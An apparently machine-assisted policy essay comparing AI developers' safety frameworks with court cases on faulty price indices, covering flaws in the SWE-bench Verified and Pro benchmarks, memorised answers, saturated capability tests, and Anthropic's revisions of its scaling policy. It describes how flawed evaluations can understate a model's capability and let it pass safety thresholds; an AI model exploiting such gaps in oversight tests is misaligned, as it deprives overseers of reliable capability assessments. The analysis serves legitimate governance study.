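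OpenAI tested the models differently because o1 did not support the tools that o3-mini used, but it wrote that better scaffolding would probably raise o1's score. At the time, the blogger thezvi complained in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that o1 did so badly on many of the preparedness tests that they could not be taken seriously as assessments, and doubted that OpenAI had tested the model it released.

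### The medium level disappears first

In April 2025, ten months before it withdrew SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI removed the level it had adapted the test to detect. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) drops the "low" and "medium" levels on the grounds that they "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that these were the first changes to the framework since its launch.

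OpenAI also split model autonomy into three categories. AI self-improvement remained a tracked category, with thresholds that require action. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became research categories, to be studied until OpenAI understood the threats better. A model now reaches the high threshold for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI must then tighten its security.

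Under the new framework, test scores are one input to these decisions. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for automated tests in advance, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the results with other evidence and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. OpenAI doesn't give the threshold scores in the framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, points out that the framework omits the details of the capability tests.

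SWE-bench Verified moved to the self-improvement category. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, the first under the new framework, OpenAI reported 71% for a version of o3 that it had trained not to refuse requests. It accepted that the models were competent at well-specified coding tasks, but considered these much simpler than a research assistant's work. The models did worse on harder tests, with o3 reproducing 44% of a sample of code changes by OpenAI staff and scoring 18% on PaperBench, which asks a model to replicate published AI research. OpenAI concluded that neither model had reached the high threshold.

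### What the audit found

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, published on 23 February 2026, announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the test and advised other developers to do the same. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were the cause.

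OpenAI took the 138 tasks that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the hidden tests required details that the model could not have determined. One task required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. In 26 more, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. The other seven had assorted faults.

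The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that could solve none of them would score at most 83.6%, so the slowdown near 80% came at least partly from the test.

OpenAI also looked for leaked answers. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized information from the release notes of the software it was repairing. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task to find out what they had memorized. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number.

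This is good evidence that the models had seen some answers, but it doesn't show how many, because OpenAI published striking examples without an overall rate. GPT-5 had access to the answers and might have revealed some to the models, although OpenAI used a second model to check for that.

### A successor that lasted months

OpenAI recommended using SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, until a better benchmark is available. According to Clauday's blog post *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on Verified and 45.9% on Pro with the same scaffolding. If Magic had set its 50% threshold on SWE-bench, a model with the same scores would have passed it by about 31 points on Verified and missed it by about four on Pro.

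Clauday's conclusion that half of the model's apparent skill was leakage doesn't follow, because even a model that had memorised nothing would do worse on harder tasks. The method used to separate difficulty from leakage on LiveCodeBench needs a second model that has seen neither set of problems. Such a model is hard to find for SWE-bench, because its problems and their fixes were already public in 2023, and any model from before then would be too weak to solve many of them.

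OpenAI later audited the successor, SWE-bench Pro, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. It estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken, and it retracted its recommendation. By then the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

Those figures imply that models can pass some broken tasks. If 30% are broken, about 512 tasks are sound, but a model that scores 80.3% has passed 587, so it must have passed at least 75 broken ones. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their hidden tests check too little and accept an incomplete fix. Human reviewers gave this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. The audit of SWE-bench Verified was unlikely to find many faults of this kind because it examined only tasks that o3 often failed.

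### Which way each fault points

A task that rejects correct answers makes a model look less capable than it is, so OpenAI could wrongly judge a dangerous model to be below a danger threshold and release it without safeguards. This is a worse mistake than the unnecessary caution that usually results when leaked answers or lenient tests make a model look more capable than it is.

Let *b* be the share of tasks that no model can pass honestly, and *m* the share that a model passes only because it has seen the answers. If *S* is its score, the share *a* of the sound tasks that it can really solve is

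a = (S − m) / (1 − b)

The two faults cancel out when *m* = *bS*. With *b* at 16.4%, a score of 80% is too low unless memorised answers account for more than 13 points of it. GPT-5.2's 31 suspicious successes come to 6.2 points, but it may have memorised answers to sound tasks as well. For recent models, it isn't clear whether the score is too high or too low. The benchmark did not exist until August 2024, so older models had less chance to see discussions of it, though they too may have seen the original fixes. Their scores are more likely to be too low.

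If a model remembered nothing and passed none of the 82 flawed tasks, the correction is as large as it can be:

| Model and scaffold | Reported score | Corrected score, at most | OpenAI's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, Agentless | 40.9% | 49% | Low autonomy |
| o3-mini, Agentless | 39% | 47% | Medium autonomy |
| o3-mini, internal tools | 61% | 73% | Medium autonomy |
| o3 without refusals, internal tools | 71% | 85% | Below high for self-improvement |

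The figures for o3-mini and o3 are rougher, because OpenAI ran those models on 477 tasks and did not say how many of the 82 were among them.

Leaked answers can also lead a company to set a new threshold too high, if it bases the threshold on an old score. Suppose a model scores 80%, largely from memory, and does no harm. The company may decide that 80% is a safe level and set its threshold at 90%. A later model that scores 85% without having seen any answers would be far more capable than the first, but would still fall below the threshold.

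### Which findings need a second look

The o1 rating needs one most. o1 may have solved about half of the sound tasks, which use real codebases that are harder than the toy repositories in the definition of medium. OpenAI could answer that a model that fails half the time doesn't "execute" such tasks, and the definition sets no required success rate. But that answer is hard to reconcile with o3-mini's medium rating, since o1 did better on the only scaffold both models used.

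Changing o1's autonomy rating to medium would correct the record but not change the release decision, because OpenAI could deploy models rated medium for autonomy and had already rated o1 medium overall for persuasion and weapons risks. The same is true of GPT-4.5, which the *GPT-4.5 system card* also rates low on autonomy and medium in two other categories. GPT-4o's low rating is less affected because OpenAI based it on other tasks, such as setting up a language model on a cloud server.

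The correction does not change the finding that o3 was below the high threshold. OpenAI had already treated o3's SWE-bench score as a sign of competence and relied on its weaker results on other tests. An 85% score on short, well-specified tasks would still not show that o3 could do a research engineer's job. The equivalent finding for o3-mini is less certain, for a reason unrelated to the withdrawal. The model scored 0% at reproducing OpenAI's own code changes, but OpenAI suspected that it was confused about how to call its tools, so the score is weak evidence of whether it could do the work.

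Forecasts need checking too. OpenAI describes forecasting progress in autonomous coding as an important part of its framework. The best models gained six points on SWE-bench Verified in six months, and anyone who extrapolated from that would have expected slow progress and planned safeguards for a later date. Over a similar period, scores on SWE-bench Pro rose by 57 points, more than tripling. That test had its own faults, but they can hardly explain such a large rise.

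Old findings also matter after a model is retired, because OpenAI can apply them to new models. Under the 2025 framework, a model that OpenAI distils or fine-tunes from one it found to be below the high threshold ordinarily needs no further safety measures, unless there is reason to think the new model is significantly more capable. An error in the original finding therefore carries over to the models derived from the original.

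### Whether OpenAI owed a replacement

OpenAI didn't promise to use any particular test, so the framework doesn't oblige it to replace SWE-bench Verified with another coding benchmark. It did commit to developing or adopting tests that indicate when a model may have reached each threshold, and to running a set of automated tests before every covered deployment. Whatever its reason for dropping SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI needs a new test to keep that promise only if the remaining ones can't indicate when a model may have reached a self-improvement threshold. A court implied a substitute for LIBOR because nobody could calculate the dividend without one, but OpenAI can still judge a model's capability by other means.

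The framework gives less guidance on reassessment. OpenAI wrote that it would "reassess our evaluations as needed", but that phrase appears in a passage about new techniques for getting the most out of a model. The framework requires a new assessment when a model is new, or when a change in how it is deployed makes the old report unsuitable. Discovering that a test was faulty meets neither condition. On the wording alone, OpenAI could leave every old finding unchanged. In its February 2026 announcement, OpenAI discussed the framework but did not say whether any earlier rating had changed.

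The purpose of the framework supports a limited duty to reassess past ratings. OpenAI's decisions are supposed to take account of "information about the methodological robustness of evaluation results", and an audit that finds 82 flawed tasks is such information. It would make little sense to consider such a fault if it were found the day before a release but ignore it if it were found the day after. In the later audit, OpenAI warned that flawed tests can misrepresent safety cases. Reopening every rating would be wasteful, so OpenAI should do so only where the fault could have made a model seem safer than it was, the score mattered to the rating, and the company still relies on the result, either for a model in use or for one derived from it.

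This would take little work for these models. If OpenAI kept its results for each task, it could drop the 82 flawed tasks and recalculate the scores without rerunning anything. Where the answer remained in doubt, it could say so, as it did in 2026 when it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a new model. Outsiders can also do some of the checking. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by the independent research group Epoch AI, describes runs on 484 of the 500 tasks. Epoch AI significantly upgraded the scaffold it uses for these runs in the same month that OpenAI gave up the benchmark.

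## Price indices that were still published but had lost their accuracy

After OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, anyone could still run the test and get a score. People who sign long contracts have the same problem when a publisher keeps issuing an index that no longer measures what they cared about. This is harder for a court than the end of LIBOR, because the formula still produces a number and one side wants to keep using it. Judges usually rule for that side. A British charity and an American oil company both failed to get out of using an index they thought had become inaccurate. An aluminium producer succeeded, but other courts have rarely followed that decision.

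### Barnardo's and the meaning of "replacement"

The children's charity Barnardo's has a staff pension scheme that the pensions magazine IPE put at £688 million. The scheme raises pensions each year in line with the Retail Prices Index (RPI), up to 5%. The RPI lost its status as an official national statistic in 2013, as the law firm Clyde & Co (2019) noted in a comment on the case.

For some goods, statisticians calculate the RPI by averaging price ratios, which gives too high a figure when prices rise and fall. Suppose one shop raises the price of a shirt from £10 to £20 while another cuts it from £20 to £10. The ratios are 2 and 0.5, and their average is 1.25, so the index shows a 25% rise although the two shirts together still cost £30. If the shops swap prices again the next year, the index rises by another 25%. The Consumer Prices Index (CPI) mostly uses the geometric mean, which in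 this example is √(2 × 0.5) = 1, or no change.

Barnardo's wanted to switch from the RPI to the CPI, which usually rises more slowly, so members would have received smaller pension increases. According to vLex's *Court Of Appeal Rules On Changing Pension Increases From RPI To CPI*, the switch would have cut the scheme's deficit by about £36 million on the usual valuation, or £74 million based on the price an insurer would charge to take over the pensions.

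The scheme's rules defined the RPI as the official index "or any replacement adopted by the Trustees without prejudicing Approval", where "Approval" meant approval by the tax authorities. Barnardo's thought this let the trustees replace the RPI with any index they considered more suitable. The members' representatives thought it covered only an index that the publisher had issued to replace the RPI. The trustees stayed neutral and asked the courts to decide.

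Writing for a unanimous UK Supreme Court in *Barnardo’s (Appellant) v Buckinghamshire and others (Respondents)*, Lord Hodge (2018) agreed with the members. People don't naturally call something a replacement while the original is still available, though the word can be used that way. The word order suggested that somebody would replace the RPI first and the trustees would then adopt the replacement. The definition also covered the RPI being "replaced or re-based". Only the publisher could re-base the index, by resetting its starting value to 100, so presumably the publisher would do the replacing too.

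Barnardo's objected that on this reading the trustees would have nothing to decide and the tax authorities would have nothing to approve. Lord Hodge answered that the government already published several price indices in 1991, when the lawyers drafted the rules, and might have replaced the RPI with more than one index.

Barnardo's also argued from purpose, which had persuaded one judge in the Court of Appeal. It said a sensible drafter would want the trustees to be able to drop an index that stopped reflecting the cost of living, especially as another rule prevented Barnardo's from cutting pensions it was already paying. Lord Hodge accepted that such a power might have been desirable, but the drafter seemed to have trusted the official index and not to have foreseen that it would fall out of favour. He held that the argument therefore relied on hindsight, which "is not legitimate".

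He also gave the text more weight than he might have in a commercial contract, because pension members don't negotiate the rules, may join decades later, and can't easily find out what the drafters knew. Campbell, who had acted for the charity, doubted in *Barnardo's v Buckinghamshire and the interpretation of pension schemes* (2018) that this emphasis on the text helps members much. She argued that members can't realistically be expected to understand a trust deed without expert help, that they learn little from an ambiguous clause with or without its background, and that their lawyers can get the old tax guidance anyway. She is right that the clause was ambiguous, but more background would usually favour the employer, who was there when the lawyers drafted the rules.

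Clyde & Co called the position across British pension schemes a "lottery" because it depends on each scheme's wording. In 2018 the government declined to give every scheme the power to switch, and it later chose to repair the index instead. From 2030 statisticians will calculate the RPI using the methods of an index closely related to the CPI, but will keep the RPI's name. Barnardo's pensions should then follow the repaired index without any decision by the trustees.

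Under Lord Hodge's approach, it matters who replaces an AI benchmark. xAI didn't publish MASK, so its MASK-Rectified would not count as a replacement under a clause like this one. OpenAI had built SWE-bench Verified with the original test's makers, so OpenAI's withdrawal of it was closer to a publisher's decision.

### Gulf Oil and the price of old oil

In June 1972 Gulf Oil agreed to supply jet fuel to Eastern Air Lines until January 1977. According to *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. v. Gulf Oil Corp* (1975), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the fuel price followed the average of the prices that three oil companies posted for West Texas Sour, a type of American crude, as listed in the trade publication *Platts Oilgram*. Gulf drafted the contract and had good reason to like this clause, because the previous one let it pass on only half of any rise in the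 price of crude.

In August 1973 the US government froze the price of "old" oil, meaning each well's output up to its May 1972 level. Companies could sell anything above that level, called "new" oil, at any price, and each new barrel also released one old barrel from control. A well that went from 100 barrels to 150 therefore had 50 new barrels, 50 released barrels and 50 that the government still controlled. After the Arab oil embargo that October, uncontrolled oil rose from about $5 a barrel to $11. *Platts* kept listing only the controlled price, which stayed at about $5.

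Eastern bought 100 million gallons of jet fuel a year from Gulf. A barrel of crude yields about 40 gallons, so this required 2.5 million barrels, and the $6 gap was worth up to $15 million a year. In March 1974 Gulf threatened to stop deliveries within 15 days unless Eastern paid more, and Eastern sued.

Gulf relied on impracticability. Under section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in nearly every American state, a seller may be excused if an event both sides had assumed would not happen makes performance commercially impracticable. Judge King held that the event must also have been unforeseeable, and that the seller must not have taken on the risk.

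Gulf failed on each point. *Platts* still printed the prices the parties had chosen, so they could still calculate what Eastern owed. The contract allowed substitute indicators only if *Platts* stopped publishing, and Gulf hadn't followed the procedure for choosing them. The government was already controlling oil prices when the parties signed, and Gulf had been pressing it to stop. Everyone in the industry knew that Middle Eastern supplies were insecure. Gulf had drafted the contract and could have protected itself in it.

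Gulf also could not prove a loss. It put the cost of its crude at about $9.50 a barrel for most of 1974, but that figure included profits that some parts of Gulf made by selling to other parts. Its own books showed a cost of about $2.44 for a barrel it had produced in the United States. Gulf had earned some $800 million in 1973, its best year until then, and more than $1 billion in 1974. The judge ordered it to keep supplying Eastern at the contract price.

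The listed price of $5 was probably still what buyers paid for West Texas Sour, since most of it was old oil. But it no longer represented the price of crude in general, which was what it had been used for. An AI benchmark can fail in the same way if it still measures its own tasks correctly after they have stopped representing the wider capability.

### Alcoa's rewritten price

Alcoa, the American aluminium producer, agreed in 1967 to smelt aluminium for Essex, a wire maker. The contract ran to 1983, and Essex could extend it to 1988. The price started at 15 cents a pound. Three cents of that covered non-labour costs and rose with the Wholesale Price Index for industrial commodities. The economist Alan Greenspan helped Alcoa design the pricing formula, and both companies checked the index's record. Alcoa hoped to earn about 4 cents a pound and thought its profit could be anywhere from 1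 to 7 cents.

Electricity was the largest of these costs, and after 1973 its price rose much faster than the index. Judge Teitelbaum (1980) listed the yearly figures in *Aluminum Co. of America v. Essex Group, Inc*. In this selection, the two middle columns use 1967 = 100.

| Year | Price index | Alcoa's non-labour costs | Alcoa's profit per pound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 102.5 | 110.5 | 5.8 cents |
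| 1973 | 125.9 | 147.1 | 4.5 cents |
| 1975 | 171.5 | 289.4 | 0.2 cents |
| 1977 | 195.1 | 450.1 | −4.7 cents |
| 1978 | 209.4 | 574.2 | −10.5 cents |

By 1978 the formula paid Alcoa 3 × 2.094 ≈ 6.3 cents a pound for costs of 22.7 cents. Alcoa stood to lose more than $75 million over the rest of the contract. Essex was paying about 36 cents a pound for the metal and reselling some of it for about 73.

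Alcoa first argued that both companies had made a mistake. American courts can undo a contract if both sides were wrong about a basic assumption, the error makes the exchange badly unbalanced, and the harmed side had not accepted the risk of that error. In *Sherwood v. Walker* (1887), a farmer sold a pedigree cow for her slaughter price because he thought she was barren. She turned out to be pregnant and worth far more, and the court let him cancel the sale.

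Essex replied that Alcoa had merely predicted prices badly, which the law doesn't excuse. Teitelbaum disagreed. He thought the mistake was about whether the index could track Alcoa's costs, which was already a fact in 1967. This is the weakest step in the judgment, because almost any failed forecast could be redescribed as a mistake about the forecasting method. Teitelbaum also had to set aside an official comment to the Restatement that a wrong prediction does not count as a mistake.

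Teitelbaum was more convincing about risk. Essex pointed out that the contract capped the price at 65% of a published market price but set no minimum to protect Alcoa, which suggested that Alcoa had accepted the risk of a low price. Both companies had studied the index and expected it to keep Alcoa's profit between 1 and 7 cents. Teitelbaum thought Alcoa had accepted the risk of a low profit within that range, but not the risk of losses far outside it.

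Teitelbaum held that impracticability and the related doctrine of frustration of purpose also entitled Alcoa to relief. He distinguished Gulf's case because Gulf had not proved any loss, and he rejected Judge King's view that a foreseeable event can never excuse a seller. Sellers in other cases had lost much less. Union Carbide, for instance, had been refused relief when its cost of making ethanol rose by 75% and it faced a loss of $5.8 million.

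The usual remedy would have been to cancel the contract. But aluminium had become so valuable that cancellation would have handed Alcoa a windfall and left Essex without its supply. Teitelbaum wrote a new price instead:

price = min(ceiling, max(contract price, Alcoa's costs + 1 cent))

Suppose Alcoa's costs are 30 cents a pound, the old formula gives 22 and the ceiling is 35. Essex pays 31 cents, which gives Alcoa a profit of one cent a pound. If the ceiling is only 28, Essex pays 28 and Alcoa loses 2 cents a pound. The one-cent profit is the bottom of the range both companies had expected, so Essex kept its good bargain while Alcoa still bore the part of the risk it had knowingly taken.

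Teitelbaum expected the objection that courts should not write contracts for people. He replied that the companies had written their own contract and needed help only with a problem they had not foreseen. He also said that he now knew far more than they had in 1967, and that Essex would have no reason to negotiate if courts never intervened. Among the critics, the contracts scholar John Dawson argued in 1984 that judges have no particular skill at redesigning failed ventures and no good claim to impose new terms on an unwilling party. Alcoa and Essex settled before an appeals court ruled.

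Teitelbaum noted in an appendix that some other countries are less reluctant to intervene. German courts sometimes adjust a contract by splitting the unexpected burden between the parties. Under Italian law, a party can end a contract that has become excessively burdensome unless the other side offers fair new terms.

### Why courts usually enforce a poor measure

A published index is very useful even when it fits badly, because anyone can look it up and neither party controls it. All such indices drift somewhat from the costs they stand for. If courts corrected every expensive drift, the losing side would always have a case, and the parties could not use the index to settle disputes.

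Parties also choose how much drift to accept when they pick an index. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which published Alcoa's index, warns in its guidance on price clauses that detailed indices may follow particular costs more closely than broad ones but are more likely to disappear. Test designers face a similar choice, because a narrow set of tasks may track one danger closely but be obsolete within a year.

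Parties usually get something for the risk they take. The contract gave Gulf a buyer for a new refinery's output, and in return Eastern got lower base prices than under the old agreement. If the judge had removed the clause once it became expensive, Gulf would have kept its buyer while Eastern lost part of what it got in return.

These disputes look easier in hindsight than they were, because once an index has failed, it seems that any competent lawyer would have included a clause to deal with the failure. The complaint also comes from whoever is losing money, so an employer has a strong reason to investigate an index that overstates inflation and very little reason to investigate one that understates it.

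### Whether the reasons hold for safety promises

The argument from certainty applies well to safety frameworks, because the people who rely on them are in much the same position as pension members. They didn't negotiate the framework, many will first read it years later, and they can't see the company's internal discussions. If a company could drop a published threshold whenever it lost faith in the test, outsiders could no longer tell from the text what the company had promised.

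But Lord Hodge's reading protected the pension members partly because the RPI's error happened to favour them. If the RPI had understated inflation, the same reading would have cut the real value of their pensions. AI tests can also err in either direction. When scores are too low, a company may release a model that its promise was meant to stop, without breaking the wording of the promise.

The argument from risk works only against the company, which, like Gulf, drafted the promise, chose the measure and could have added a clause in case the measure failed. It is fair to hold the company to a test that turns out to be too strict. The public received nothing in exchange for accepting a test that is too lenient, had no chance to ask for a better one and, unlike Alcoa, had not accepted even a limited range of error.

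Suppose that when the company behind the Test T pledge chose its 50% threshold, it compared test scores with results from slow laboratory trials and found that they never differed by more than 6 points. Auditors later find that the test is wrong by 20 points. The table gives the threshold under three approaches.

| Approach | Scores are 20 points too low | Scores are 20 points too high |
|---|---|---|
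| Keep the published number | 50% | 50% |
| Correct only the error beyond 6 points, as in Alcoa's case | 36% | 64% |
| Correct the whole error | 30% | 70% |

If scores are too low, the company should move to 30%. Teitelbaum's method would make the public bear the first 6 points of error, which it never agreed to do. If scores are too high, the company should keep to 50% until it has openly amended the promise. It may have a good case for 70%, but it should make that case before a model is waiting for release.

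The pledge is to pause above 50%, not 30%, so a score of 45% doesn't require a pause. As *Wood v. Capita* showed, a court won't use a clause's purpose to rewrite a clear trigger. But the company never promised that a model scoring below 50% would be safe. Once it knows about the fault, it can't honestly cite a score of 45% as evidence of safety. Any broader commitment it has made to manage severe risks still applies.

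Lord Hodge's objection to hindsight doesn't rule this out. He was deciding what a drafter had meant in 1991, and later events could not change that. A company deciding whether to release a model next month is looking forward, and it would be reckless to ignore a fault it already knows about. Hindsight is a greater danger when the company wants to discount a bad result. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI looked mainly where scores were likely to be too low. A company that had just crossed its own threshold would be tempted to look only for faults that had made its score too high.

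Gulf's failure to prove its costs suggests a way to guard against that temptation. A company that says a test exaggerates its model's abilities should publish the task-by-task results, explain how it chose the tasks it checked, and let an outsider repeat the analysis. Until it does, the published threshold should stand.

Companies could fairly complain that this treats them unequally, since they must honour a number that is too strict but may not rely on one that is too lenient. Some might stop publishing numbers, as xAI did with its limit on dishonesty. That is a real drawback, because vague promises are harder to check. But a company can amend its promise without anyone's consent, a remedy that Gulf and Barnardo's lacked. The public can't amend the promise, and a company that benefits from a lenient test has as little reason to replace it as Essex had to renegotiate. A rule like Italy's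 would give the company a reason, because it could keep relying on the faulty test only if it offered a fair correction.

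## Anthropic's thresholds after the tests stopped ruling them out

Essex and Eastern Air Lines each wanted to keep a measure that had drifted in their favour. Anthropic had a different problem, because it relied on tests to show that a model was still too weak to need stronger safeguards, and by late 2025 its models were passing many of them. Anthropic could no longer use the scores to rule out danger, although passing didn't prove that a model was dangerous.

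Anthropic has issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4 in July 2026, which was still current that November. In those versions it replaced its tests, revised its thresholds and changed what happens when the evidence is unclear. It then told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, a judgment based on what it expected from models it had not yet released.

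### A pass mark of 50%

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) defined AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, each with its own safeguards. Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. A model reached ASL-3 for autonomy if it succeeded at more than 50% of a set of tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours and might be steps towards a model copying itself and surviving without human help.

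It wasn't clear which tasks Anthropic meant, because an appendix listed some but apparently only as examples. When Anthropic tested Claude 3 Opus in early 2024, it used five tasks and called the passing score a "yellow line", a warning level below the real threshold. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical post on an AI safety forum, accused the company of passing off the threshold itself as a warning. After an Anthropic employee objected, another commenter reread the text and concluded that the 50% applied to all tasks of that kind and the five were a sample, and the critic withdrew the accusation.

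The same commenter made a better point, which is that five tasks are too few. Suppose a model can solve 60% of all such tasks, so that it is over the threshold. On five tasks drawn at random, the chance that it solves two or fewer is

0.4⁵ + 5(0.6)(0.4)⁴ + 10(0.6)²(0.4)³ ≈ 0.32

The test would therefore have nearly a one-in-three chance of missing a model it was meant to catch. Anthropic may have reduced this risk by counting a task as passed if the model succeeded in only a tenth of its attempts, but that doesn't help if the five tasks happen to be unusually hard.

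Anthropic soon replaced the tasks too. In the October 2024 entry of its public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), it admitted that it had moved on from "the specified placeholder tasks" without changing the policy first. It thought the old wording was ambiguous about whether it had to, and that the new tests were stronger. It also admitted that it had finished one round of testing three days late, that some tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best out of a model, and that the tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for.

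Anthropic was probably right that the new tests were better. But a reader who found a list of tasks in the policy would have expected advance notice of a change. Anthropic wrote the ambiguous sentence, so section 206 of the Restatement would tend to favour that reader.

### Version 2.0 replaces the tests with a burden of proof

In October 2024 Anthropic stopped naming tests in advance. Version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy instead required it to make a positive case that each model was far enough below each threshold, using whatever tests it thought best. According to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), fixed tests might miss new risks or be too strict, and the best tests changed so often that having the board approve them beforehand was impractical.

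Anthropic turned the two-to-eight-hour tasks into a "checkpoint". A model that reached it would get more testing but would no longer automatically require stronger safeguards, because Anthropic had decided that such abilities didn't call for ASL-3. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research instead. A model would cross it by fully automating the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or by dramatically speeding up AI progress.

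That was a much higher bar, and SaferAI, a group that rates safety frameworks, criticised the new policy as weaker and vaguer. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* agreed about the research threshold, but pointed out that the old policy had been less precise than people remembered.

The new policy was stricter than a list of tests in one respect. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) says that if the company can't show that a model is below a threshold, "we will act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". So when a test stopped working, Anthropic had to find other evidence or treat the model as over the threshold. Magic's promise, by contrast, requires nothing of the company until a model scores above 50%.

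Anthropic dropped another promise in version 2.1, in March 2025. It had said it would define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It now considered this needlessly complicated, since thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and instead promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic said explicitly in the policy's changelog that it had removed the old commitment, but mentioned only the new one in the summary on its website.

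The timing of the changes is open to criticism. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards, and under the old promise it would have needed tests for ASL-4 by then. Eight days before the release, version 2.2 took effect and narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said that few employees could steal a model and that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of people misusing one. This explanation is plausible, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had given it before the standard was about to apply.

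| Version | Threshold for autonomy or AI research | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Over 50% on tasks that take an expert 2–8 hours | Tasks of a specified kind |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Automates an entry-level researcher, or dramatically accelerates progress | A case that the model is well below the threshold |
| 2.1, March 2025 | The same two abilities, now as separate thresholds, AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 | The same |
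| 3.0, February 2026 | Compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Anthropic's assessment in periodic risk reports |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Replaces all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of progress | The same |

### When Anthropic had to test again

Version 1.0 required new tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", including during training, and also every three months. Version 2.0 kept the fourfold trigger but extended the interval from three months to six, because staff had been rushing from one round of testing to the next with no time to improve the tests.

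Effective compute combines computing power with better algorithms. If a new model performs as well as the old one would have with four times the training compute, effective compute has risen fourfold. In 2024 Anthropic estimated that the computing power used to train leading models was growing 4.2 times a year, and that better algorithms were worth another 2.8 times. Together that is about 11.8 times a year, so a fourfold rise takes

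ln 4 / ln 11.8 ≈ 0.56 years

At the 2024 pace, effective compute would take a little under seven months to rise fourfold, so the six-month rule would usually have come first and the compute trigger would have added little. The compute trigger matters most when progress accelerates. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would rise fourfold in about three and a half months, while the six-month rule would still allow six.

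Nobody can observe effective compute directly. Testers infer it from benchmark scores, as *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* noted, and benchmarks saturate. Version 3.4 also replaces the fourfold trigger with a judgement. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and between reports it analyses any model it determines is "significantly more capable" than those it has already covered.

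### Saturated tests and a staff survey

The burden of proof first mattered for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic had not determined that Claude Opus 4 crossed the weapons threshold, but it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models.

The same problem arose in AI research within months. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), Anthropic reported that the model had roughly reached the cut-offs it used to rule out AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher. One test asks a model to speed up the training of a small language model. The cut-off was a fourfold speed-up, and Opus 4.5 averaged 16.5-fold. Anthropic therefore also relied on a survey of 18 of its staff who used its coding tool heavily, none of whom thought the model could do all of an entry-level researcher's job.

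By February 2026, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the staff survey had become the main evidence. Anthropic described most of its automated tests as saturated. On a test of making low-level code run faster, the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental scaffold, above the cut-off of 300, which Anthropic equated with 40 hours of expert work. With the usual scaffold, the speed-up was less than half as large. Anthropic asked staff whether, with three months of better scaffolding and tools, the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. None of the 16 respondents believed it could.

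Sixteen people is a small sample. Even if Anthropic had chosen them at random, a result of zero would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to 17% of their colleagues believing it, since 1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17. The answers also changed within two months, when one of 18 respondents thought Claude Mythos Preview was already a replacement and four gave it an even chance of becoming one within three months. Anthropic expected these numbers to fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as they had for Opus 4.6, but it didn't do so this time.

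Following up was reasonable if people had misunderstood the question, but it would have been better to question those who said no as closely as those who said yes.

It is also hard to get calibrated answers from surveys like this. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, cited earlier research that found this difficulty with similar questions. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster when they had taken 19% longer. METR also thought Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before it could do all of it, which a survey about replacing a junior colleague would not detect even if every answer were right.

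Outside testers had also run out of hard tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, because the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It had ten working days to run a few tests of its own.

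In its 186-page risk report of August 2026, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests had saturated, according to a blogger's reading of the report (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

### Whether the threshold or the proxy had failed

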